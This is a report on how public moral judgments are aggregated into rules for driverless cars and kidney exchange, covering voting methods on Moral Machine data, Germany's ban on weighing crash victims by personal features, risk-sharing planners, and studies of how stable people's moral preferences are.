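Averaging the voters' probabilities instead of their weights avoids this. Under the model, the first two voters each choose x with probability 0.84 and the third with probability 0.001, so the mean is 0.56, which favours x. Noothigattu and colleagues describe averaging the voters' predicted rankings as the ideal and averaging their weights as a practical substitute. Their test suggests that the two methods rarely conflict in the Moral Machine data, at least under the fitted models.

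Even if strong feelings ought to count for more, that wouldn't justify the third voter's extra influence, because the weights measure how consistently a voter chooses, not how strongly the voter feels. A weight of −3 means that the voter almost never chooses x, while a weight of −1 means choosing it about one time in six. A person can consistently prefer one thing to another without caring much about it. And with so few answers per voter, a large weight may not reflect consistency or feeling.

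A simple fix is to scale each voter's list of weights to the same overall length before averaging. In the example, the weights become +1, +1 and −1, the average is +1/3 and x wins. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) takes this approach and points out that choosing by the averaged weights then maximises the average satisfaction of the people consulted. This scaling brings the method closer to one person, one vote, but it also gives someone who is nearly indifferent between all the options as much influence as someone with firm convictions.

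### A minority of 30%

Even with this repair, averaging gives minorities less than their share. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) imagine a population of two groups, with no disagreement within either. The lists of weights, which they call preference vectors, all have the same length. This prevents any individual from having undue influence, as Feffer (2023) explains in a plain-language summary of the same title.

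We can picture each group's priorities as an arrow from a common starting point. Two groups agree about every crash if their arrows point the same way and about none if they point in opposite directions. In between, the share of cases they dispute is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees, provided that the options differ evenly in all directions, so groups at 90 degrees disagree about half the time. The averaged arrow lies between the majority's and the minority's. The share of disputed cases decided the minority's way is the angle between the average and the majority, divided by the angle between the minority and the majority.

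For a minority of 30% at 90 degrees, the averaged arrow goes 0.7 in the majority's direction for every 0.3 in the minority's. It therefore points 23.2 degrees from the majority's arrow, about 26% of the way to the minority's. At 150 degrees, the minority's arrow points partly against the majority's, so much of its effect is to shorten the average rather than turn it. The average is then 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, about 12.5% of the way to the minority's. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

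| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute (%) | Disputed cases a 30% minority wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17 | 29.6 |
| 60° | 33 | 28.3 |
| 90° | 50 | 25.8 |
| 120° | 67 | 21.1 |
| 150° | 83 | 12.5 |
| 180° | 100 | 0 |

When the two groups nearly agree, the minority gets almost its full 30% share, but little is at stake. As they disagree more, its share falls sharply. Real groups are more varied than these two, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem persists when people within a group differ.

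It isn't obvious that the minority deserves 30%. If the two groups held a majority vote on every crash, the minority would lose every time, so averaging treats it better. But in ordinary politics, people who lose one vote can join a different majority on the next issue, or persuade some of the winners and try again. A fixed set of weights applies the same priorities to every crash until someone replaces it.

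In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) looked for a fixed set of weights that would treat minorities better. They proposed the angular mean, which treats each person's weights as an arrow and averages the arrows' directions instead of the numbers. It picks the arrow with the smallest sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. If 70% of people share one arrow and 30% share another, the chosen arrow lies 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, measured by angle. The minority then wins 30% of the disputed cases, as long as the two groups' arrows are less than 180 degrees apart.

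With more groups, the guarantee is weaker. Baharav and colleagues prove that the rule will agree with each group on at least that group's proportional share of all comparisons, again assuming that the options vary evenly in all directions. The agreements counted include comparisons that nobody disputes. The ordinary average already meets this standard for the 30% minority at 90 degrees, since the two agree 63% of the time.

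On the Moral Machine data, the choice of method made almost no difference. Baharav and colleagues used 137 preference vectors that were only 21 degrees apart on average, and even the worst-served voter agreed with the result on about 81% of comparisons. These voters are probably countries, since later work with one of the same authors describes a Moral Machine dataset of the same size with one voter per country. If so, the closeness of the vectors shows that national averages are similar, but it is little evidence about disagreements between people in the same country.

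To test the effect of greater disagreement among voters, the researchers kept only the two features that spread the vectors furthest apart. The worst-served voter then got 0.4 times their proportional share under the ordinary average and 1.9 times under the angular mean. Proportionality protects sizeable groups but does very little for isolated ones. One voter in 137 has a proportional share of only 0.7% of comparisons, so even 1.9 times that share is about 1.4%.

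### Exaggerating to win

All of this assumes that people answer honestly. But people who know that a survey will determine how every car on the road is programmed have a reason to answer tactically. Feffer and colleagues analyse this as a game in which each group can report any arrow and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true priorities.

The majority can always get its way. Suppose again that the minority is 30% of the population, that the groups are 90 degrees apart and that the minority reports its views honestly. The majority can exaggerate the difference between them by reporting an arrow tilted 25.4 degrees from its true priorities, in the direction away from the minority's. The average then matches the majority's true priorities exactly, and the minority's share of disputed cases falls from 26% to zero. The minority can't improve this result by changing its own report.

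A minority that makes up a share α of the population can move the average at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)) away from the majority's report. For a 30% minority, this limit is also 25.4 degrees. If the groups' true views are less than 154.6 degrees apart (180 minus the limit), the game has a stable outcome in which neither group can gain by changing its report, and the majority wins every dispute. If they are further apart, no pair of fixed reports is stable, because one of the groups can always gain by changing its report.

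Moral Machine visitors had little reason to answer strategically, since the site was presented as a study of opinion. Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group could do so without coordinating if they knew the sizes of the groups and which way the average leaned. That seems to overestimate how much effort people will put into one answer in a million. Strategic answering is a more realistic danger if a manufacturer or a campaign can send thousands of supporters to an open website whose results will be binding.

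Other ways of combining the answers resist manipulation better but have drawbacks. One is to take the median of each weight separately, which is the middle value when all the voters' values are put in order. No individual can gain by lying, although a group acting together sometimes can. But when one group has more than half the voters and they all agree, the median is always their value. The minority then loses every dispute even if everyone is honest, which is worse than under averaging. Another option, the geometric median, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, but it does not reliably prevent individual manipulation.

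Under random dictatorship, a computer draws one person at random, and that person's weights become the rule. In theory, nobody has a reason to lie, because anyone's answers might be the ones that count, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of setting the rule. Economists who studied the idea in the 1970s found it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

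For cars, the effect would depend on how often the draw took place. A single draw for the whole fleet would give the minority a 30% chance of deciding every crash and a 70% chance of deciding none. A new draw for each crash would divide the decisions proportionally, but two identical crashes could then end differently because different people were drawn. Some of the dictators would also hold views that almost everyone else rejects.

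Feffer and colleagues doubt that a cleverer formula can reconcile groups with conflicting values. They want participants to be able to debate their differences, which a website that collects clicks does not allow.

### Asking what people would accept

These methods all look for one best rule. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, instead ask which options a society should consent to. In their model, each voter rates the options and says which are acceptable. The result is a list of permitted options, which may be empty, and someone else later chooses from it.

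They give three reasons for leaving an option off the list: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option is available. To protect minorities, they adapt the economist Hervé Moulin's idea that a group should have veto power in proportion to its size. In the basic version, 30% of the voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than 70% of the other possibilities to it. This lets a minority rule out the outcomes it considers worst without giving it control over the rest.

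In the basic version, an option can pass with hardly any support if its opponents dislike it for different reasons, because they may not agree on enough better alternatives to block it. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that measures a group's size against the number of people who approve of the option, not against the whole electorate. If the other 70% approve, a 30% minority counts as 30/70, or about 43%, and needs to agree on only a little over 57% of the possibilities. Under this version, an option can never pass if fewer than half the voters approve of it.

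They tried these rules on several datasets, including the Moral Machine's. For that test, they fitted one set of 24 weights to each country's answers and treated the 137 countries as voters. Each candidate was a policy made up of 24 random weights. The researchers ran 60 simulated elections with 100 candidates in each.

In all 60 elections, the basic veto rule permitted at least one policy that most countries rejected. Typically, 28% of countries approved the least popular policy it permitted, compared with 61% under the preferred version of the rule. Every election also included at least one policy that all 137 countries approved. When the researchers added their filter for clearly better options, only policies with unanimous approval remained.

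The minority veto was almost never needed here. Even a bare majority requirement never let through a policy that a minority could have blocked under the basic rule. In a parallel test with individual people's views on kidney allocation, the majority requirement let such a policy through in 37 of 60 elections. One would expect this difference if combining each country's answers hides the disagreements inside it. A country of a few million people also had the same voting weight as one of a billion.

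No country or visitor consented to anything, because the researchers generated the approvals by formula. In half the elections, they counted each country as approving its highest-scoring 20%, 30% or 40% of policies. In the other half, they counted it as approving policies that agreed with it on most of the dilemmas where its weights gave a clear answer. The test also assumed honest voting. It shows how the rules behave on data of this kind, but the apparent unanimity is not evidence that the world would accept a particular way of programming cars.

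Still, collective consent uses the public's answers to set limits within which a legislature or regulator has to decide and defend its decision, whereas the voting system uses them to choose who lives in each crash. It is also possible to identify which group vetoed an option, but not which voters are responsible for an averaged weight.

It also invites people to judge whole rules instead of single crashes, and some moral views make sense only at that level. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of someone who does not want a rule to harm protected groups disproportionately. Whom that person would spare in one crash depends on who dies in the others, but the survey forces them to answer without that information.

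Flanigan and Si prove that the standard models for such data cannot represent priorities of this kind. The most extreme ones don't show up in the answers, so collecting more comparisons would not reveal them. Flanigan and Si count equal treatment among the priorities that can get lost, which fits Bigman and Gray's finding that most people chose to treat people equally regardless of sex or wealth when a survey offered that option. Voters in Dong and colleagues' system could in principle reject a rule because it treats people unequally, but they could not do so in the system's Moral Machine test, since the countries' opinions of each policy came from the same forced comparisons.

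### What the designers left open

Noothigattu and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept and list several weaknesses, including that Moral Machine users may have known little about the issues or answered in haste. They expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out when they combine the voters' preferences. However, averaging will not remove a bias that most voters share. The preference for executives over homeless people may be such a bias, since the visitors who later used the site's sliders mostly set social status to equal treatment.

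A better-informed electorate is possible on a smaller scale. Some of the same researchers used the approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the organisation and had a stake in it. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models fitted to their answers predicted about 90% of their choices. It seems hard to assemble an equivalent group for everyone who uses a road.

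The designers also concede that the choice of features is contestable. They ask whether gender and profession should help decide who lives, and they note that the data contain no information about probabilities or degrees of harm. Because these choices were made before voting began, a voter who thinks profession is irrelevant can choose not to give doctors extra weight but cannot remove profession from the list of features.

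Averaging makes this worse. Suppose 90% of voters give doctors no extra weight and the other 10% give them +1. The average is +0.1, so a car that chooses the highest score will always save the doctor in a crash where nothing else differs. The 90% have little to complain about if they were merely indifferent, but if they believed that a car should never consider people's jobs, a tenth of the electorate has overruled them.

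The system is supposed to use the averaged weights only when the car has no technical means of avoiding the dilemma and no legal constraint settles what it must do. Noothigattu and colleagues regard building in ethical and legal principles as the most important next step. These principles would not have to cover every case, because the vote could fill the gaps. How much the vote decides therefore depends on the law. A law against choosing between people by age, sex or profession would make most of the 23 features unusable. The public's weights would then determine little more than how to count people, whether passengers come before pedestrians and what difference it makes to cross on a red light.

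## Germany's rule against ranking people in crashes

Since July 2021, German law has allowed driverless cars on public roads but forbidden their software to weigh one life against another by personal features. The rule came from a committee of fourteen experts, who reported more than a year before the Moral Machine team published its results.

### Fourteen experts, twenty guidelines

The federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016. Its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, and the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation. The commission's report (2017) describes five working groups, five full meetings, a hearing with outside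 experts, and test drives in experimental cars. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the working group on unavoidable harm.

The commission issued twenty guidelines. Most concern ordinary safety, liability and data, and under one of them, engineers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. Guidelines 7 to 9 cover the crashes that still happen.

Guideline 7 puts human life above other interests the law protects. If a car can prevent injury to a person by damaging property or hitting an animal, its software must do so. The commission saw that a fixed order of priority could cause more harm than it prevented, since the damaged property might be a road tanker that spills its oil or part of a city's power grid. It adopted the order anyway because engineers can implement it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

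Under Guideline 8, genuine dilemmas, such as a decision between one human life and another, cannot be standardised or programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", because they depend on the details of the situation. German law makes it unlawful for a driver to kill one person to save several others, but a court looking back at the emergency may not find the driver culpable. The commission doubted that a programmer could turn such a retrospective judgment into a general rule.

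Guideline 9 contains two prohibitions, a permission and a further limit:

- Software must make no distinction by personal features, for which the commission's examples are age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims, which means sacrificing one person to save another.
- Manufacturers may be justified in programming cars, in a general way, so that fewer people are hurt.
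- People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries are hard to reconcile. A car that steers towards one pedestrian to avoid five reduces the number of injuries, but it also seems to offset one victim against the others. The commission tries to separate the two by relying on a court judgment about hijacked aircraft.

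### The hijacked aircraft

A German statute of January 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court declared it void the following year. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), gives two grounds. First, the federal government had no power to pass such a law, because the constitution did not let it use military weapons in disaster relief. Second, shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and the human dignity that Article 1 of the constitution guarantees. The state would be using their deaths as a means to save others and so treating them as "mere objects".

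The judges called it an unrealistic fiction that people who board a plane consent to the state shooting it down. They also rejected the argument that the passengers would probably die soon anyway, because the constitution protects life and dignity equally however long a person has left. The state must protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means. The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting at an aircraft that carried only the attackers, because they were responsible for the danger and could end it.

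If passengers with minutes to live keep their full protection, it is hard to see why a pensioner with ten years left should have less protection than a child. This counts against one common reason for sparing the child, which is that the child has more years to lose.

The judgment also seems to rule out programming a car to reduce casualties at someone's expense. The commission replied that the programmer, unlike the officer who orders the shot, does not know who the victims will be. A program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people nobody can identify in advance but protects everyone from infection. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, gives the same answer in a TUM interview, *Programmers should not decide who lives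 and who dies*. He adds that severity also matters, so a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several.

The aviation case weakens this answer, because that statute was also a general rule, passed before anyone knew which aircraft a terrorist might take, and the court still struck it down. A car with good sensors also detects particular people before it steers towards one of them. The condition of equal benefit is hard to meet too. If cars always protect the larger group, someone who usually cycles alone gains less than someone who usually travels with a family.

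The commission's reasoning might even support favouring children. Everyone who grows old was once young, so a rule that protected children could benefit each person over a lifetime, unlike a rule that favoured women. To rule out ranking people by age, the commission therefore needs the court's other idea, that a life has the same worth however much of it remains.

The commission held that anyone a car kills is wronged and that nobody has a duty to die for others. But it thought a different answer might be right when several lives are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. In that case, it seemed reasonable to require the action that kills the fewest people. The members could not fully agree on this and recommended further study.

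### What parliament enacted

The government sent parliament a bill in March 2021. According to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, it became law almost unchanged. The act permits driverless vehicles in areas that the authorities have approved. The bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

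1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority.
3. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not apply any further weighting by personal features.

The explanatory notes cite the ethics commission and repeat its examples of age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. They present the list as illustrative, so social status would presumably count too. The notes also say that lawmakers could never cover every dilemma and that general limits for programmers are more suitable.

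These conditions omit Guideline 9's other restrictions, which are the ban on offsetting victims and the rule about uninvolved people. A manufacturer therefore knows that its car must not prefer a child to a pensioner, but not whether it may swerve into one person to save two. Kirchmair criticises the act for not regulating dilemmas comprehensively. He argues that a state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights includes minimising harm, possibly even when that means offsetting lives.

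The ban on weighting still lets a car use a person's age to prevent a crash, though not to decide whom to hit in one. Germany's traffic code tells drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children and older people, and the act requires driverless cars to obey the rules that apply to drivers. A car may therefore treat a child on the pavement as someone who could run into the road.

### Triage and disability

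The Constitutional Court faced a related question during the Covid-19 pandemic, when disabled people feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care ran short. In December 2021 it ruled that parliament had failed to protect them, in breach of the constitutional ban on disadvantaging people because of disability. The judges accepted that doctors could choose between patients by their chances of surviving the current illness, but worried that a doctor might wrongly treat a disability as a sign that the patient would not survive.

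Parliament responded in December 2022 by adding a section to the Infection Protection Act. According to the news site osna.fm, it allowed doctors to consider only the probability of short-term survival and forbade them to consider age, gender or disability. Doctors challenged the statute, and in September 2025 the court declared it void by six votes to two.

The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains that the section infringed health workers' freedom of occupation. The law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) notes that limits on doctors' freedom may be permissible in principle, but that the federal government lacked the power to impose these ones. The decision therefore did not establish a right for doctors to rank patients as they see fit. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners stress in *Triage-Entscheidung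 des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the court did not rule on the substance. They urged the states to agree on uniform protection against discrimination.

The duty the court set in 2021 therefore remains, but the national statute meant to fulfil it no longer stands. Legitimacy here depends on who makes a rule as well as on its content, since a legislature without the authority to do so could not validly enact even a ban on discrimination that the constitution might require in some form.

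German law also treats physical condition differently in hospitals and on roads. A doctor may consider whether a patient is likely to survive, and frailty can affect that estimate. Cars may not be programmed to use physical constitution. Saving the most lives can mean putting a frail patient second in intensive care, but in a crash it can mean hitting a sturdier person instead of a frail one, who is more likely to die from the same impact.

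### The public's preference for children

The German rules match some of the preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors and contradict others. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the survey effects given below. An effect of 0 would mean no preference.

| Visitors' preference | Effect | German position |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 | Required |
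| More people over fewer | 0.51 | Reducing injuries may be justifiable, but guideline 9 bans offsetting |
| Young over old | 0.49 | Forbidden |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 | Not mentioned in guidelines 7 to 9 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | Forbidden if status is a personal feature |
| Fit people over large people | 0.16 | Forbidden |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Forbidden |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | Guideline 9 protects uninvolved people |
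| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | Not mentioned in guidelines 7 to 9 |

Age is the most serious conflict because the preference for the young was so strong. Awad and colleagues warned in their 2018 paper that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why. They also expected a strong public backlash when a driverless car sacrifices children. They thought ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected its conclusions.

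This prediction about public acceptance may well be right. It is a reason to explain the rule before the first such crash, but not in itself a reason to change it. Judges don't consider how angry the public would be when they decide whether to uphold an unpopular defendant's rights. The prediction is also less certain than the size of the effect suggests, because support for ignoring age varies so much with how the question is worded.

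The philosopher John Harris goes further and denies that the survey has any moral value. Paulo and colleagues report that he compares it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. They think he goes too far. Laws can change, and democratic lawmakers may respond to moral preferences as they do to others. But a majority in a constitutional democracy may not override fundamental rights. Paulo and colleagues are especially wary of votes against an identifiable minority, and give the example of a population that is 70% elderly voting on whether cars should save the old or the young.

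This limit is unusually firm in Germany because the constitution forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Article 1, which protects human dignity. Even the two-thirds majorities that can change most of the constitution cannot remove that protection. If human dignity forbids programming a car to prefer a child, forty million answers in favor of doing so would not make it legal.

But the aircraft judgment concerned a state that would kill people deliberately, and it did not decide what a car should do when it will certainly hit one of two people. The commission acknowledged that the judgment was controversial among constitutional lawyers and in ethics, though it said lawmakers should follow it. A poll cannot remove a right, but someone still has to work out what the right covers, and fourteen appointed experts have no special authority to do that for everyone.

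Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, makes a similar complaint, which Paulo and colleagues quote. He sees nothing wrong with trusting specialists but finds it "unfortunate" that ordinary people had no chance to say what they wanted, especially where the experts disagreed. His point is strongest on the question that divided the commission, whether a car should save the greater number when everyone is already in danger. The public could be consulted on that question without having to rank people by who they are. By contrast, Parliament adopted the rule on personal features, which gives that rule a democratic basis the commission alone could not provide.

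### From choosing victims to sharing risk

In ordinary traffic, a driverless car's software predicts how nearby road users may move, compares many possible paths and repeats the calculation several times a second. Each path carries some probability of a collision and some expected severity. German law describes the task in roughly this way. The implementing regulation, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires a car to detect people, animals and objects, weigh the risks to all affected interests and choose a suitable manoeuvre. The weighing must comply with the act's ban on using personal features.

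The European Commission's expert group on driverless mobility, chaired by Bonnefon, recommended a similar approach in September 2020. It thought regulators might be unable to specify exactly what a car should do in every unavoidable crash, but that a car's behaviour in a dilemma could be ethical if it followed from a general way of distributing risk that made roads safer and treated categories of road users more equally. Pedestrians and cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of the harm on roads, so a car might have to give them extra room. That extra room would depend on how exposed people are in traffic, not on their age or sex. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, also agreed that driverless cars should be free to balance risks or estimated harm at any time.

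Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich published a planning method of this kind in 2023. For each possible path, the software multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm to each person, estimated from facts such as speed, mass and the angle of impact. It then gives the path a penalty that combines several principles, including the total risk, the inequality between people's risks and the risk to whoever is worst off. The method also accounts for who is responsible for the danger and excludes paths that impose too much risk on anyone. The researchers tested it on about 2,000 simulated traffic situations.

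These principles can favour different paths. Suppose a car passing between a lorry and a cyclist can take any of three positions in its lane. The figures are invented and show the risk of serious injury per million passes.

| Position | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Difference | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 1 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Middle | 5 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Near the lorry | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 8 |

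Minimising total risk puts the car near the cyclist, and protecting the person at greatest risk puts it in the middle. Strict equality of risk puts it near the lorry, even though both people would be safer if the car were in the middle. If the three measures count equally, the positions score 27, 18 and 24, so the car takes the middle position, which has the lowest score. If only total risk counted, the car would move towards the cyclist.

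The engineers therefore still have to choose moral weights, but the weights apply to principles and not to kinds of people. These weights seem a better subject for public consultation than the Moral Machine's choices. Everyone who uses roads has an interest in how engineers set them, and many people are passengers one day and cyclists another. Dilemmas remain, however, because when a collision with one of two people is certain, the same formula determines which of them the car hits.

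Few German cars have put any of this into practice. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a parliamentary research paper from May, reports that neither driverless cars nor less advanced systems, which sometimes hand control back to a driver, are on the roads in significant numbers. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for the less advanced systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand. Some German manufacturers planned to launch driverless taxis during the year. According to the studies and industry statements the paper reviews, the greatest obstacle is the lack of common international rules and technical standards.

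If the taxis arrive, the Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand access to their software and algorithms. Inspectors could check whether a planner uses age or sex to weigh lives. They would find it harder to judge how much risk a planner may shift from a passenger to a cyclist, because the act's conditions for avoiding accidents set no numerical limit.

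## Kidney exchange and the stability of people's judgments

A kidney exchange could rely less on the public's judgments than a driverless car would. The software can first help as many patients as possible and use the public's preferences only to choose between solutions that help the same number. Researchers have also used kidney cases to test whether people would give the same answers on another day, which was an assumption behind surveys about cars.

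### Swapping donors

Most people have two kidneys and need only one, so a relative of a patient with kidney failure may be willing to donate one. But the relative's blood type may be incompatible with the patient's. Type O donors can give to anyone, type A donors to patients with A or AB, type B donors to patients with B or AB, and type AB donors only to AB patients. A kidney exchange lets incompatible patient-donor pairs trade donors.

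For example, Ruth has type A blood and her husband has type B. Sam has type B and his sister has type A. Neither donor can donate to their own relative, but Ruth's husband can give to Sam, and Sam's sister can give to Ruth. Then Tom, who has type B, joins with his wife, who has type A. Ruth can trade with Sam or with Tom but not with both, because her husband has only one kidney to give. Either way, two patients receive kidneys and one keeps waiting, so counting patients doesn't settle whether Sam or Tom should get the kidney from Ruth's husband.

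Real exchanges also use loops of three or four pairs, and chains that begin when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. Surgeons perform all the operations in a loop at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own relative has a kidney. Finding the best combination in a large pool is too hard to do by hand, so the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use software.

That software has to choose between Sam and Tom, and if nobody gives it a rule, the result depends on details of the program. Most exchanges attach weights to the possible transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) say in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that committees often set these weights in an opaque and ad hoc way. In the United States, the weights have depended partly on which hospital registered the pair.

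### A tie-break from 289 respondents

Freedman and colleagues tried to derive the weights from the public's judgments instead. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk in 2016 and 2017, and began by asking 100 people to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants listed age 80 times as something to consider, behaviour that affects health 53 times, general health 44 times and having dependants 18 times. The researchers kept the top three. Their instructions had given age as an example, which probably inflated its total.

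They then reduced each characteristic to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each pair should receive a single kidney.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Comparisons won (%) | Score |
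|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | Healthy | 94 | 1.000 |
| 30 | Light | Cancer in remission | 77 | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63 | 0.103 |
| 70 | Light | Healthy | 56 | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 44 | 0.036 |
| 70 | Light | Cancer in remission | 36 | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24 | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 6 | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the model behind the voting system for cars. It treats each comparison as a contest and gives every contestant a score p, so that

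P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The researchers used a computer to find the scores that best fit all 8,092 answers. Only the ratios between scores matter, so they set the highest to 1. For the top two patients in the table, the model predicts that a respondent will choose the healthy one with probability 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81%.

The adapted software solves the matching problem twice. On the first run, every transplant counts the same, and the software finds the largest number of patients it can match. On the second, it considers only solutions that match that many patients and picks the one with the highest total score. If Sam is 30, Tom is 70 and they are otherwise alike, Sam gets the kidney. But if a loop of three pairs competes with a swap between two, the software chooses the loop, whoever the patients are.

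Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because they had never asked anyone to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another. The hypothetical car at the start of this report had no such limit and hit two pensioners to spare one child.

The researchers tested the tie-break in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without it. The software matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate without the tie-break, but with it, the software matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest.

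That is a large effect for a rule that only breaks ties. One likely reason is that a patient who loses a tie stays in the pool and has the same low score in the next tie. Almost all of the effect fell on pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had type O blood or the donor had type AB. The other pairs usually found a match either way. The respondents could not have taken this into account, since they answered before the simulations were run and had read only a short description of how kidney waiting lists work.

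Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights. They say a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They also say that whoever judges the cases should be able to get expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

### Why 90% does not mean nine times the value

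If 90% of people choose one patient over another, the Bradley-Terry model gives the first patient nine times the second one's score, because 0.9 divided by 0.1 is 9. Like the weights in the voting system for cars, the scores reflect how predictably people choose, not how much they care. People can choose very predictably even when the difference between two patients is trivial.

*Indecision Modeling* gives the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. Someone who is content to flip a coin does not think that one patient is worth nine of the other, but forced choices could easily produce that ratio, or an infinite one if everyone chose the lighter drinker.

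In Freedman and colleagues' results, the top score is 361 times the bottom one. If the scores measured the value of each patient's life, a hospital should save one healthy 30-year-old who seldom drank rather than 360 people aged 70 who had drunk heavily and had cancer in remission. The researchers reject this reading. They point out that the top patient scores over four times as much as the next, but that this doesn't make saving the top patient four times as important.

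They also replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the software matched nearly the same patients. A tie-break therefore needs little more than the order, which a survey of this kind can supply. A car that adds up weights to compare groups of different sizes also needs the distances between the scores to be meaningful.

### Asking the same people again

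Even a ranking is useful only if people would give the same one again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people repeat their judgments by giving them 60 choices per session about who should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices, three designed to be easy and three to be hard, appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the layout to make these repeats harder to recognise.

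In one hard case, Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependant, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependants, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Overall, 53% of answers favoured Patient A.

For each repeated case, the researchers counted how often a person departed from their most frequent choice. In the larger of the two studies, people did so about 1% of the time in the easy cases and 12 to 14% of the time in the hard ones. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

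These percentages make people look steadier than they are. Someone who picks Patient A 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The measure can't exceed 50%, and even a person who tossed a coin every time would average only about 41% over 20 repetitions, because they would usually pick one patient more often by chance.

Careless clicking does not explain the reversals well. Participants had to confirm each choice, and in the repeated cases they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds in the case above, compared with 9.1 seconds for their other answers. Reversals were more common when participants' answers to the other questions implied that they saw little difference between the two patients.

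Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction in about 80% of cases. Models of two different people did so in about 73%, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 answers, while the models of different people used answers from all their sessions. By this method, even simulated respondents who always followed a fixed rule agreed with themselves only 89% of the time.

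Several of the same researchers ran a larger study for *Moral Change or Noise?* in 2025. It had up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and described each patient by eight features. Six cases appeared twice in every session. Average reversal rates ranged from 6% to 20% and were higher for cases with more trade-offs. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. These 404 may be more conscientious than average, so judgments in an ordinary survey could be less stable.

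| Study | People analysed | Sessions | Departures from a person's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
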